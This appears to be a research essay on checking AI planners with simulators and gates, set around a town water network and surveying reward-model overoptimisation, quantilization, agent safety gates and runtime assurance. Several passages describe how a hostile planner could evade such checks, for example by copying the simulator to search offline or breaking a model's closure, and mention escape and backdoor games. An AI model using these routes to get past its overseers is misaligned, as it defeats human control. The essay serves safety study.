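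The controller had 1,088 parameters (adjustable numbers) and still exploited the simulator, a network with about 1.7 million that predicted the game. The evolutionary search did not need to understand the simulator's faults, because it tried enough controllers to run into them. A simulator that has the advantage in accuracy, one of the four kinds of capability gap, can therefore still be exploited by a planner with enough search. Simulators made of equations have the same weakness. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions simulated swimmers that gained free energy from errors in the collision mechanics.

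Between 2018 and 2020, researchers who trained agents in learned simulators developed two main defences. The first was to start each simulated run from a state that a real agent had visited and simulate only a few steps. With a one-step error of 1%, the overlap after five steps is still at least 95%. The second was to train several simulators on the same data and have the agent avoid plans for which their predictions differ, a simple kind of pessimistic planning. The predictions tend to match where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so the agent stays close to what the data supports.

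The town could copy both defences. It could preview the next five hours, read the meters, and then preview the five hours after that, but it would miss a tank that will run dry tomorrow evening because of a decision made this morning. It could also run every schedule through five simulators and refer it to an operator if their predictions differ. The referrals would use up the operators' time, and if none of the simulators had a variable for sediment, all five would predict clear water.

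### Searching against a learned judge

Some checkers score a plan directly instead of predicting its consequences, and search finds their errors too. Companies train language models partly with *reward models*, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model's answers are optimised heavily against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the large one.

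They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite, with n as high as 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so as to earn higher scores. With both methods the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n the large model's score followed

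R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, where further optimisation has destroyed everything that the earlier optimisation gained.

Random noise in the small model's scores can't explain the fall. If each score were the true score plus bell-curve noise, picking higher scores would still raise the true score, though by less than the scores predict, as with the optimizer's curse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer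 helps.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, gave better results, so improving the checker helps. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same d, with almost the same gap between the small reward model's score and the large one's. In this experiment, more optimisation against the checker made the check less reliable, but a more capable planner did not make it worse. That is encouraging for weak checkers, although the experiment compared only two sizes of language model, and neither could work out the checker's flaws and deliberately exploit them. Gao and colleagues warn that their trends may break down for models that can.

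Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a rule for how much optimisation a checker can support, which Gao and colleagues had looked for without finding a clean answer. If the checker learns from M comparisons and the optimisation has a KL budget of K, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K passes log M, further search brings no gain and may do harm. The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable quality with noise-free labels and about 95% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

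The rule suggests that improving a checker takes much more data. Raising the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. Under best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as much data supports at most about ten times as many candidates. The theory also assumes that quality follows a bell curve, and it covers only average quality, which a rare disaster may barely change.

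In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximises a fixed score, which only approximates what its designers want. They prove that under certain conditions such an agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it is capable enough, while an agent that acts at random is safe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. An agent making random changes would struggle to get even one accepted, so the grid would keep running much as before. The designers would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about their preferences to make the score itself safe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still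 yields useful results.

The proof relies on the assumption that most outcomes the agent could bring about are nearly worthless to people, so maximising the wrong score almost certainly leads to one of them. This assumption seems fair for an agent with very broad powers. It fits the town less well, because pumps and valves can affect a town in only a limited number of ways.

### Limiting submissions and hiding scores

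If search finds the simulator's errors, the town can limit the search by capping the number of schedules the planner submits. In the retry example, a cap of ten a night cuts the chance of a false pass from 63% to 1%, but the town gets a worse schedule. If the savings from acceptable schedules follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten is about 1.5 above, so the town gives up around half of the gain over an average schedule.

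A nightly cap doesn't limit the risk over a longer period. An AI that submits ten variants of the same harmful schedule every night for a year makes 3,650 attempts, and the chance that at least one passes is about 97%. The town would have to count similar schedules together across nights and stop accepting them after a few rejections. The cap also does little if the AI can test schedules elsewhere. Anyone can download EPANET, so a planner that knows the network could build a close copy of the town's simulator, search against it without limit, and submit only the best schedule it finds.

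Hiding the simulator's scores slows down a planner that has no copy of the simulator. For the 97-node network that Wen and colleagues used, a full report on a 24-hour run would contain 2,328 pressures, each of which could help the planner find where the simulator is weak. A bare "approved" or "rejected" would give it far less information. Ha and Schmidhuber thought that seeing the simulator's internal state made it easier for their controller to find the simulator's errors. But their evolutionary search needed only each controller's total score, so a planner could still search this way if a preview hid the internal state but reported a score.

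Hiding scores makes honest mistakes harder to fix. The planner in *AIvilization v0* could repair its plans because the simulator returned the first step that failed. Without that information, a careful planner has to guess what went wrong, and the town may run yesterday's schedule again. The town could give the reasons for a rejection to a human operator instead of the AI, but the operator would then have to do some of the planning.

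### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that limits the search by design. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) introduced it. The method starts with a base distribution D of actions that people have reason to trust, such as the schedules that the town's human operators would write. It ranks these actions by a score, such as money saved, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, the town runs a random schedule from the best-scoring 1%.

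The method has a guarantee that does not depend on the score being right. As Carey sets it out, a quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiply both sides by the harm that the action does, which is never negative, and add up over all actions. The left side becomes the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the right side becomes c/q, where c is the expected harm from the base distribution:

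expected harm ≤ c/q.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the operators' schedules causes a serious incident, so c = 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the chance of an incident is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 1%. It reaches 1% if every harmful schedule is in the top 1% by score. Out of 10,000 typical schedules, the top 1% is 100, and if the one harmful schedule is among them, the quantilizer picks it one time in 100. A planner that always takes the top-scoring schedule would pick it every time if the simulator's error gave it the highest score.

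Because the bound depends only on c and q, it doesn't weaken as the planner improves, as long as the AI can't influence the base distribution or the random draw. The bound also explains when a cap on submissions works. If the town draws 100 schedules from the operators' distribution and runs the best one, the chance that any of the 100 is harmful is at most 100c, again 1%. If the AI writes the 100 schedules itself, this bound doesn't hold, because nobody knows how often its drafts are harmful.

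If savings follow a bell curve, a random schedule from the top 1% saves about 2.7 standard deviations more than the average schedule, compared with 3.9 for the best of 10,000. With q = 0.1, the saving falls to about 1.8 standard deviations and the bound on harm falls to 0.1%. Choosing q is harder when the planner is used every night. At one incident in 10,000 nights, the operators would have one about every 27 years, while a quantilizer could have one every 100 nights with q = 0.01 or about every three years with q = 0.1. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

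A less visible drawback of a quantilizer is that it can only choose actions that its base distribution could produce. If no operator would reverse the flow in the old main, the quantilizer won't either, and the water stays clear. But it will also never find a harmless schedule that no operator would think of, and finding such schedules was the reason for buying a capable planner. A new kind of task may also have no trusted behaviour to start from.

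Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when the score leaves out harms but not large benefits. If the score may miss unlimited benefits but only limited harms, either copying the base distribution or maximising the score has the better guarantee. If it may miss unlimited benefits and unlimited harms, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores, and in all three they did better than agents trained to maximise the score. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. These quantilizers were networks that imitated the top-scoring human games, so they only approximated the method in the theorem. A reply in the comments on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation that studies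 the transition to advanced AI, still calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

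## What previews of AI agents' actions have caught and missed

Engineers can preview the behavior of pumps and pipes with equations they have trusted for decades, but no such equations exist for an AI agent that sends emails, edits files and fills in web forms. Several research groups have therefore used language models as simulators. The model predicts what each action would do before the agent takes it, and a gate approves or blocks the action. The agents in these experiments were not trained or instructed to get past the gate, so the results show how often such simulators miss ordinary mistakes, but not how well they would work against a planner that searches for their errors.

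### How SafePred checks an action

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They give the example of an agent that upgraded the computer's main copy of Python while setting up a software project. This solved the immediate problem, but the computer's own services relied on the older version, and repairing them could mean reinstalling the operating system. A check that considered only the current screen and action would probably have approved the upgrade.

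When the agent proposes an action, SafePred sends it to a language model along with the task, a text description of the screen, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a list of safety rules. The model predicts what will immediately change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by permanently deleting something or blocking a later step. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long chains of predictions unreliable.

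The model then lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the model explains the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. In one test, an agent was about to type the placeholder "password" when a program asked for administrator rights. The model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and the agent stopped and waited for a person to type it.

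In the town's preview, the simulator predicts pressures and a separate test compares them with the limits. SafePred uses one language model for both steps, so if the model misreads the screen, both the prediction and the verdict can be wrong. Chen and colleagues report that the model sometimes treats hostile text on the screen as a generic warning and misjudges the risk.

### Simulators of different sizes behind one agent

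Chen and colleagues tried six language models as the simulator behind the same agent, GPT-4o, on 100 computer tasks from a safety benchmark called OS-Harm. They left out the benchmark's tasks in which the user deliberately asks for something harmful. Some of the tasks they used contain malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and others tempt it into careless shortcuts. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken a rule and whether it had completed the task. The researchers also tried alternatives that made no predictions:

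| Check on the GPT-4o agent | Tasks with no rule broken | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% |
| SafePred with Qwen3-Max | 99% | 35% |
| SafePred with SafePred-8B | 94% | 23% |
| SafePred with four other models | 92% to 98% | 19% to 38% |
| Qwen3-Max judging actions without predictions | 93% | 24% |
| General safety prompt only | 95% | 16% |
| Safety rules in the prompt only | 92% | 17% |

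The four other models were Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. One of them nearly matched Qwen3-Max, reaching 98% compliance and 38% completion. With the other three, compliance rose to between 92% and 94%, but completion stayed between 19% and 24%, about the same as for the agent alone. According to Chen and colleagues, the untuned open models had too little knowledge of the consequences of actions and often rejected reasonable exploration as too risky.

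The best simulators here were not weaker than the planner, GPT-4o. Qwen3-Max, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 are newer than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and outscore it on most general tests. The clearest cases of a weak simulator are Qwen3-8B and SafePred-8B, which have only 8 billion parameters each. Chen and colleagues made SafePred-8B by training Qwen3-8B on larger models' predictions, and it reduced the number of tasks in which the agent broke a rule from 13 to 6.

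This seems to contradict the claim that a weaker simulator adds nothing, but the training examples for SafePred-8B came from OS-Harm itself, so it may have done well partly because it had seen the tasks. A general safety prompt with no simulator also did slightly better on compliance than SafePred-8B, although the agent completed fewer tasks. GPT-4o could evidently avoid many of these violations when prompted about safety, so it was acting as an indifferent planner, and even a crude check can stop some of such a planner's harmful actions. SafePred also shows the agent the rules when it writes its first plan, so some of the benefit may come from that reminder.

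Comparing SafePred with Qwen3-Max judging actions without predictions is a fairer test of prediction, because both use the same model and rules. Compliance on OS-Harm was 99% with predictions and 93% without. On WASP, a test in which attackers hide instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages, compliance was 98% with predictions, 93% without them and 55% with no check at all. Prediction therefore seems to improve compliance, at least when the simulator is a strong model.

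The evidence is weakest for delayed harms, which were the reason for predicting consequences. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. GPT-4o alone broke no rule in 41 of them, and with SafePred it broke none in all 44. The 35.0% completion rate given for SafePred on these tasks is the same as its rate on all 100, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%. Subtracting the completed short-term tasks from all completed tasks leaves 11 long-term tasks, one more than the agent completed alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

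### A small simulator trained on examples of harm

SafePred nearly doubled the text that the models processed per task and tripled the running time. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, wanted a check that would cause almost no delay, so they built a simulator that predicts in numbers instead of words. A language model with 4 billion parameters turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far, predicts how this summary will change after the proposed action. From that prediction it computes two scores, one for immediate harm from the action and one for harm that the whole run seems to be heading towards.

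The second score is meant for harms that build up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. In training, the first harmful step in a run counted as fully risky and the steps shortly before it as partly risky. Lin and colleagues then used safe runs to set alarm thresholds that would limit false alarms.

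The system was trained on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. On other runs from the same collection, it caught 96.3% of the harmful ones, on average 3.6 steps before the harm, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. The test was small. Every false-alarm rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/27, so 3.7% is probably one safe run in 27. On three other collections, without retraining, the system caught 74% to 77% of harmful runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

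Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the four collections, where it caught only 15% to 38% of the harmful runs. In its own test, SafePred with Qwen3-Max reduced violations from 13 to one, so the difference isn't explained by the fact that its compliance rate covers every task while this measure counts only harmful runs. The new tasks may have been harder for it, and SafePred can't steer the agent towards a better action in a recorded run. Rival researchers also have little reason to tune a competing system as carefully as its developers did.

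DreamGuard is closer than SafePred to the case of a weak simulator checking a strong planner. In a live test, DreamGuard, which relies on a 4-billion-parameter model, guarded the far more capable GPT-5.1. It achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and a utility rate of 90.4%, the best combination among the checks that Lin and colleagues tried. It was probably useful because it was trained on labelled harms, a different source of knowledge from the agent's. Prediction also helped, since on one collection, scoring the present state instead of the predicted one raised false alarms from 9.8% to 25.4% and barely changed the catch rate. However, the live test doesn't show how many of the harms GPT-5.1 would have recognised if asked to look for them.

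### Harms several steps ahead

A preview may not help an agent because the prediction is wrong or because the agent uses a correct prediction poorly. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities separately.

The test used recorded runs of agents, each stopped before an action. Seven language models predicted whether that action, or one up to five actions later, would break a rule. The study's most important measure is *risk recall*, the share of real violations that the model flags. Overall accuracy can hide low recall. If 5 of 100 actions break a rule, a model that calls every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the violations.

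Several models had much lower recall for actions after the first, while their accuracy hardly changed. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to simulate the environments that agents work in, kept its recall fairly steady when it judged later actions directly.

Part of the difficulty is that these agents decide one step at a time, so there is no complete plan to preview. The simulator received only the next action, so to judge the fifth it had to predict what the agent would do in between, as well as how the environment would respond. The town's simulator, by contrast, receives all 24 hourly settings in advance. A checker for a step-by-step agent can therefore miss later harms even if it predicts the environment's responses accurately.

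### Checking an agent with its own model

Zhao and colleagues then ran four agents in three settings. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In the third, proposed actions had to pass a gate, and the agent had to revise any that were blocked. By default, the same model served as both agent and simulator.

The agents did digital tasks with rules about access and disclosure, and household tasks in a simulated home. The table gives safety scores out of 100 for the digital tasks, and the percentage of tasks completed with safety confirmed for the household tasks.

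| Agent | Digital, no prediction | Digital, optional | Digital, gate | Household, no prediction | Household, optional | Household, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

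On the digital tasks, the gate raised every agent's safety score by 3 to 10 points. A careful planner should gain almost nothing from a check by a copy of itself, so these agents probably could have predicted some harms that they didn't account for when choosing their actions. The gate may also have helped because the simulator received the safety policies with each request, while the agent may not have had them in the same form. On the household tasks, the gate helped only Gemini-3.7-Flash.

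The gate also multiplied the text processed per task by 6.31 on the digital tasks, from about 135,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 850,000, and by 3.15 on the household tasks. On the digital tasks, it lowered the task completion scores of three of the four agents by up to 8 points.

Zhao and colleagues also kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and replaced the simulator. The gate added 2.7 points to the safety score with Gemini-3.7-Flash as the simulator and 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 8.3 when Qwen checked itself. The ranking is uncertain because the same agent's score without any predictions varied from 76.8 to 78.8 between these comparisons, a large difference next to gains of about 3 points.

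### Good predictions that agents did not use

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tested whether agents benefit from good predictions by giving them a perfect simulator. In its four interactive tasks, which include a box-pushing puzzle and a robot arm, agents could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. Of nine models, only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had a higher average success rate with the copy than without it, by one and two percentage points respectively. One model's average stayed the same, and six did worse, by up to eight points.

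Llama-4-Maverick, the model whose performance fell most, used the copy in nearly every task. Agents often replanned repeatedly without making progress, and success rates fell as the number of simulations rose. Requiring agents to simulate each action first made the results even worse. The simulator did not cause these failures. However, the copy gave advice without blocking any actions, and the researchers measured success rather than harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about a gate that rejects dangerous actions.

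Larger GPT models also used the copy less often. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, compared with 61% for GPT-5-mini. If this pattern holds more widely, planners will use optional previews less as they improve. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often skipped optional safety predictions too, asking for one in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. On the digital tasks, agents nearly always changed their next action after a prediction, but at most 20% of the recorded cases went from unsafe to safe.

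Zhao and colleagues tested whether better predictions would help the gate by running each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checking the result against the safety rules. Using the sandbox instead of the agent's own predictions raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 85.1 to 84.7 and GLM-5.3-Flash's from 74.5 to 73.8. Errors in predicting the next step were therefore not what kept the scores of Qwen and GLM down. The sandbox ran one action at a time, so it could miss an action that was harmless in itself but made a later violation possible. The available safety tests may also have missed some harms.

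Zhao and colleagues also damaged the predictions by removing the explanation, replacing it with unrelated text or filler of the same length, scrambling its key words, or reversing the whole prediction. With unrelated text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains don't depend on the agent making proper use of what the predictions say. This seems right for the explanations, but the test doesn't show that the verdicts about risk were useless. In every version except the reversed one, the gate kept the original verdict, so it could still block risky actions.

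With the predictions reversed, Qwen scored 90.1 for safety and 13.7 for task completion, while Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that does almost nothing has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

In one household run, the gate correctly rejected an unsafe action, then allowed it on the second attempt. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the simulator's output recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch it could operate. It then proposed pouring again, though it wasn't trying to get past the gate. This time the simulator rated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, even though its output stated that the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed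 its safety check.

Training may help agents make better use of simulators. *WM-R1* (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps, with a reward that discouraged consulting a simulator too often or too rarely. Without this reward, some agents consulted it constantly and others hardly at all, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.2 instead of 39.8 on a set of phone tasks. The gain is small, and the score measures task success, not safety.

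### Success as the gap grows

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the capability gap in steps and counts the harms that a preview catches, which researchers would need to measure how a preview's value depends on the gap. Chen and colleagues varied the simulator but not the agent. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) varied both, with a stronger and a weaker planner and with simulators ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it measured performance on tasks that use external software tools, not harm. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner and no simulator, the agent made about 30 tool calls per task, compared with one to eight for agents with a simulator. Fewer real calls could give an agent fewer chances to do damage, but the experiment did not test this.

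Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did vary the gap, but in games. A weaker "Guard" tries to stop a stronger "Houdini", and each model plays both roles against many others. From the results, each model gets an Elo score for each role, on the scale that chess uses to rank players. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_H is Houdini's score in the game and E_G is the Guard's. With equal scores the Guard wins half the time, and with a score 400 points lower it wins about one game in eleven.

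Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general Elo, which comes from a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. An advantage in general capability was worth more in some games than in others. For a Houdini 400 points ahead of the Guard in general Elo, they estimated the Guard side's chance of success as:

- 51.7% in Debate, where a judge decides which of two debaters is right;
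- 13.5% in Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden enemy;
- 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the Guard looks for a flaw that Houdini has hidden in a program;
- 9.4% in Wargames, where an AI tries to escape from a fictional company.

In these estimates, the Guard side can use a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, if that improves its chances. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

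In these games, the Guard never simulates a plan before deciding. Engels and colleagues also instructed Houdini to win, which makes it a hostile planner, unlike the agents that SafePred and DreamGuard checked. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a preview would work, but the differences between the games support the view that no single number can describe the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, for instance, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

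In some games, extra capability eventually stops helping. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more capable at everything else. Engels and colleagues found the same limit in a simple counting game, where the programs that language models wrote stopped improving once the models had found the winning strategy. A checker that has reached the limit of its task does no worse when the planner becomes more capable.

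## Narrow simulators that are exact

Some simulators do their task as well as it can be done because the task is small. Take a single tank in the town's water network. It holds 700 cubic metres, and the pipe that fills it delivers at most 10 cubic metres a minute. If the tank holds 500 cubic metres now, it can't hold more than 550 in five minutes. A pocket calculator can work this out, and a more capable planner can't improve on the answer, even if it knows far more about the town, because that knowledge doesn't change how fast the pipe can fill the tank.

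A simulator like this has no errors for the planner to find, however many schedules it tries. The simulator can also catch a careful planner's mistakes. If the planner has misread a drawing and believes the tank holds 900 cubic metres, it will submit schedules that overflow the tank, and the simulator will reject them.

### When an exact simulator is enough

The calculation protects the town from an overflow only if three conditions hold:

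- The harm depends only on variables that the simulator computes. An overflow depends only on the water level. Brown water depends on sediment, so no calculation of levels can rule it out.
- The model is *closed*, which means that it includes everything able to change those variables within the period simulated. Suppose a neighbouring town has an emergency pipe into the same tank that can add 6 cubic metres a minute. If the model leaves this pipe out, the real level after five minutes could be 580 instead of 550.
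- What the town executes is what it simulated, from the same starting state. If the AI can change the schedule after approval, or if the reading of the tank's level is an hour old, the calculation describes a different plan.

A planner that knows more than the simulator can still do damage if it knows how to break one of these conditions. For example, a hostile AI that knew about the emergency pipe could email the neighbouring town and ask for water. People therefore have to make sure that the conditions hold, but they can do much of this work once, when they install the equipment, rather than for every schedule.

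Whether a model is closed also depends on the length of the simulation. If the tank's valve leaks 10 litres a minute when shut, the leak adds only 0.1 cubic metres in ten minutes, but 14.4 cubic metres in a day. A model that omits the leak is therefore good enough for a ten-minute simulation but could miss an overflow in a day-long one.

### The simplex architecture

Predicting the level at the next check is not enough to prevent an overflow if the valve takes five minutes to close. Suppose the town checks the tank every five minutes and allows another five minutes of full inflow whenever the tank won't overflow before the next check. With 650 cubic metres in the tank, the town would allow the inflow, and five minutes later the tank could be full. The town would then start to close the valve, but up to 50 more cubic metres could flow in before it shut.

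Engineers who build control systems for aircraft and machinery have the same problem, since a moving vehicle can't stop instantly either. One solution is *runtime assurance*, which means checking a controller while it runs and switching to something safer when necessary, instead of proving in advance that the controller is safe. A well-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Simplex pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler backup that engineers have proven safe, and a decision module switches between them.

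Proving that the backup is safe can be hard for a complicated system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore designed a version in which neither controller needs a proof. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.) With the AI as the advanced controller, each check goes like this:

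1. The planner proposes an action for the next period, such as five minutes of full inflow.
2. The backup controller adds the steps that would bring the system to a safe rest afterwards. For the tank, these are to close the valve and keep it shut.
3. The decision module simulates the whole path, the proposed action followed by the backup's steps.
4. If the whole path stays within the limits, the decision module stores it. Otherwise, it keeps the path that it stored at an earlier check.
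5. The system executes the next step of the stored path, and the cycle starts again.

At full inflow, at most 50 cubic metres enter in the next five minutes, and at most another 50 enter while the valve closes. The decision module therefore approves another five minutes of full inflow only if the level is 600 or less. At 590, it approves, and the level rises to at most 640. If the planner then proposes five more minutes, the simulated path reaches 740, so the module rejects the proposal and follows the stored path, which closes the valve. The level stops at 690 or lower. Once households have drawn it down to 600, the module can approve full inflow again.

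This safety margin keeps the planner from using the top of the tank freely, but the town can shrink it. If the module checked the tank every minute, it could approve full inflow up to a level of 640. If the planner asked for only 4 cubic metres a minute, the two five-minute periods would add at most 40 cubic metres, and the module could approve that inflow up to a level of 660, provided that the planner can't open the valve further before the next check.

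### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system always stays within its limits if the decision module is correct and the system starts with a safe stored path. They call a path *permanently safe* from a given state if following it, then repeating its last command forever, keeps the system within its limits at every step under any disturbance the model allows. For the tank, the last command is to keep the valve shut.

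The proof is by induction, which means showing that a claim holds at the start and that if it holds at one step, it also holds at the next. Here the claim is that the stored path is permanently safe:

- At the start, the engineers supply a path s₀ that is permanently safe from the starting state x₀. For the tank, they can simply start with the valve shut.
- Suppose that at check i the stored path sᵢ is permanently safe from the state xᵢ. The decision module either keeps sᵢ or replaces it with a path that is also permanently safe from xᵢ. The system then executes the first command of this path. The next state, xᵢ₊₁, is therefore within the limits, and the rest of the path is permanently safe from there.

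The proof doesn't depend on how the planner chooses its proposals, so the guarantee is the same for careful, indifferent and hostile planners and doesn't weaken as the planner improves. It also holds if the backup controller is faulty, because the decision module simulates the controller's steps before storing them. If the simulation takes too long, the system follows the path it already has.

The proof requires an accurate model and a permanently safe path. The second requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose the town adds a rule that the tank must never fall below 200 cubic metres. Shutting the valve for good is no longer safe, since households would eventually draw the tank below 200. The town would need a backup that can refill the tank as well as stop it filling. Mehmood and colleagues give examples of systems with a natural resting state. A self-driving car can stop at the side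 of the road, a drone can land, and a group of aircraft can fly in circles that don't cross until a person takes over. Some plans have no such state. For example, a backup that takes over after an email has been sent can't unsend it.

A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the safety theorem, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove that a planner keeps control if it proposes only actions from which a permanently safe path exists, the backup controller always finds such a path, and the decision module accepts every permanently safe path. Under these conditions, the module would accept every proposal from an AI that never asked for full inflow above 600 cubic metres.

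### Tests on simulated and real aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations with controllers they knew to be unreliable. In one test, 12 robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed path ten times, and all the robots reached their targets. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

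Another test used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter, guided by neural networks that issue turning instructions to avoid collisions. The networks were built for encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft flew towards the same point under the networks alone, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With a decision module enforcing a separation of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the decision module kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

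In these tests, the decision module predicted the aircraft's movements with the same model that stood in for reality, so it was exact and closed by design. The tests show that the method works with bad controllers, but not whether it works with a bad model. With real aircraft, staying only half a foot above the limit would leave almost no room for model error, although the limit was three times the near-collision distance.

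Real F-16s carry a similar but narrower system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. When there is almost no time left to avoid the ground, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including at least one who had passed out in a hard turn.

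The pilot is far more capable than this system at almost everything. The system is useful because it can't pass out or become disoriented, and because its task needs only a prediction of the aircraft's path and a map of the ground. It does nothing to prevent collisions between aircraft. The number of pilots saved is good evidence that the system works, but it isn't a success rate, because it omits crashes the system should have prevented.

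### Certificates and proof checkers

For the tank, the simulator can answer the question with two additions. Other questions have no such short calculation, but the planner may be able to supply a *certificate*, extra evidence that makes its answer easy to check. Cook (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but someone who receives them can confirm the answer in a split second by multiplying. Wei makes the same point about Sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, since a puzzle may take a long time to solve but a completed grid is trivial to check.

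A certificate can also cover a policy that runs indefinitely. For the tank, it could be the following claim: at every check, either the valve is open and the level is at most 650, or the valve is shut and the level is at most 700. To confirm that this always holds, the checker only has to look one step ahead:

- If the valve is open and the level is 600 or less, five more minutes of inflow bring it to at most 650.
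- If the valve is open and the level is between 600 and 650, the valve closes, and the level ends at 700 or less.
- If the valve is shut, the level can't rise, and the valve may open again only at 600 or less.

In control engineering, a *forward invariant set* is a set of states that a system never leaves once it enters. Finding one for a network of 50 connected tanks might take an expert or a very capable AI. Checking a proposed one can be much easier, because the checker doesn't have to simulate months of operation.

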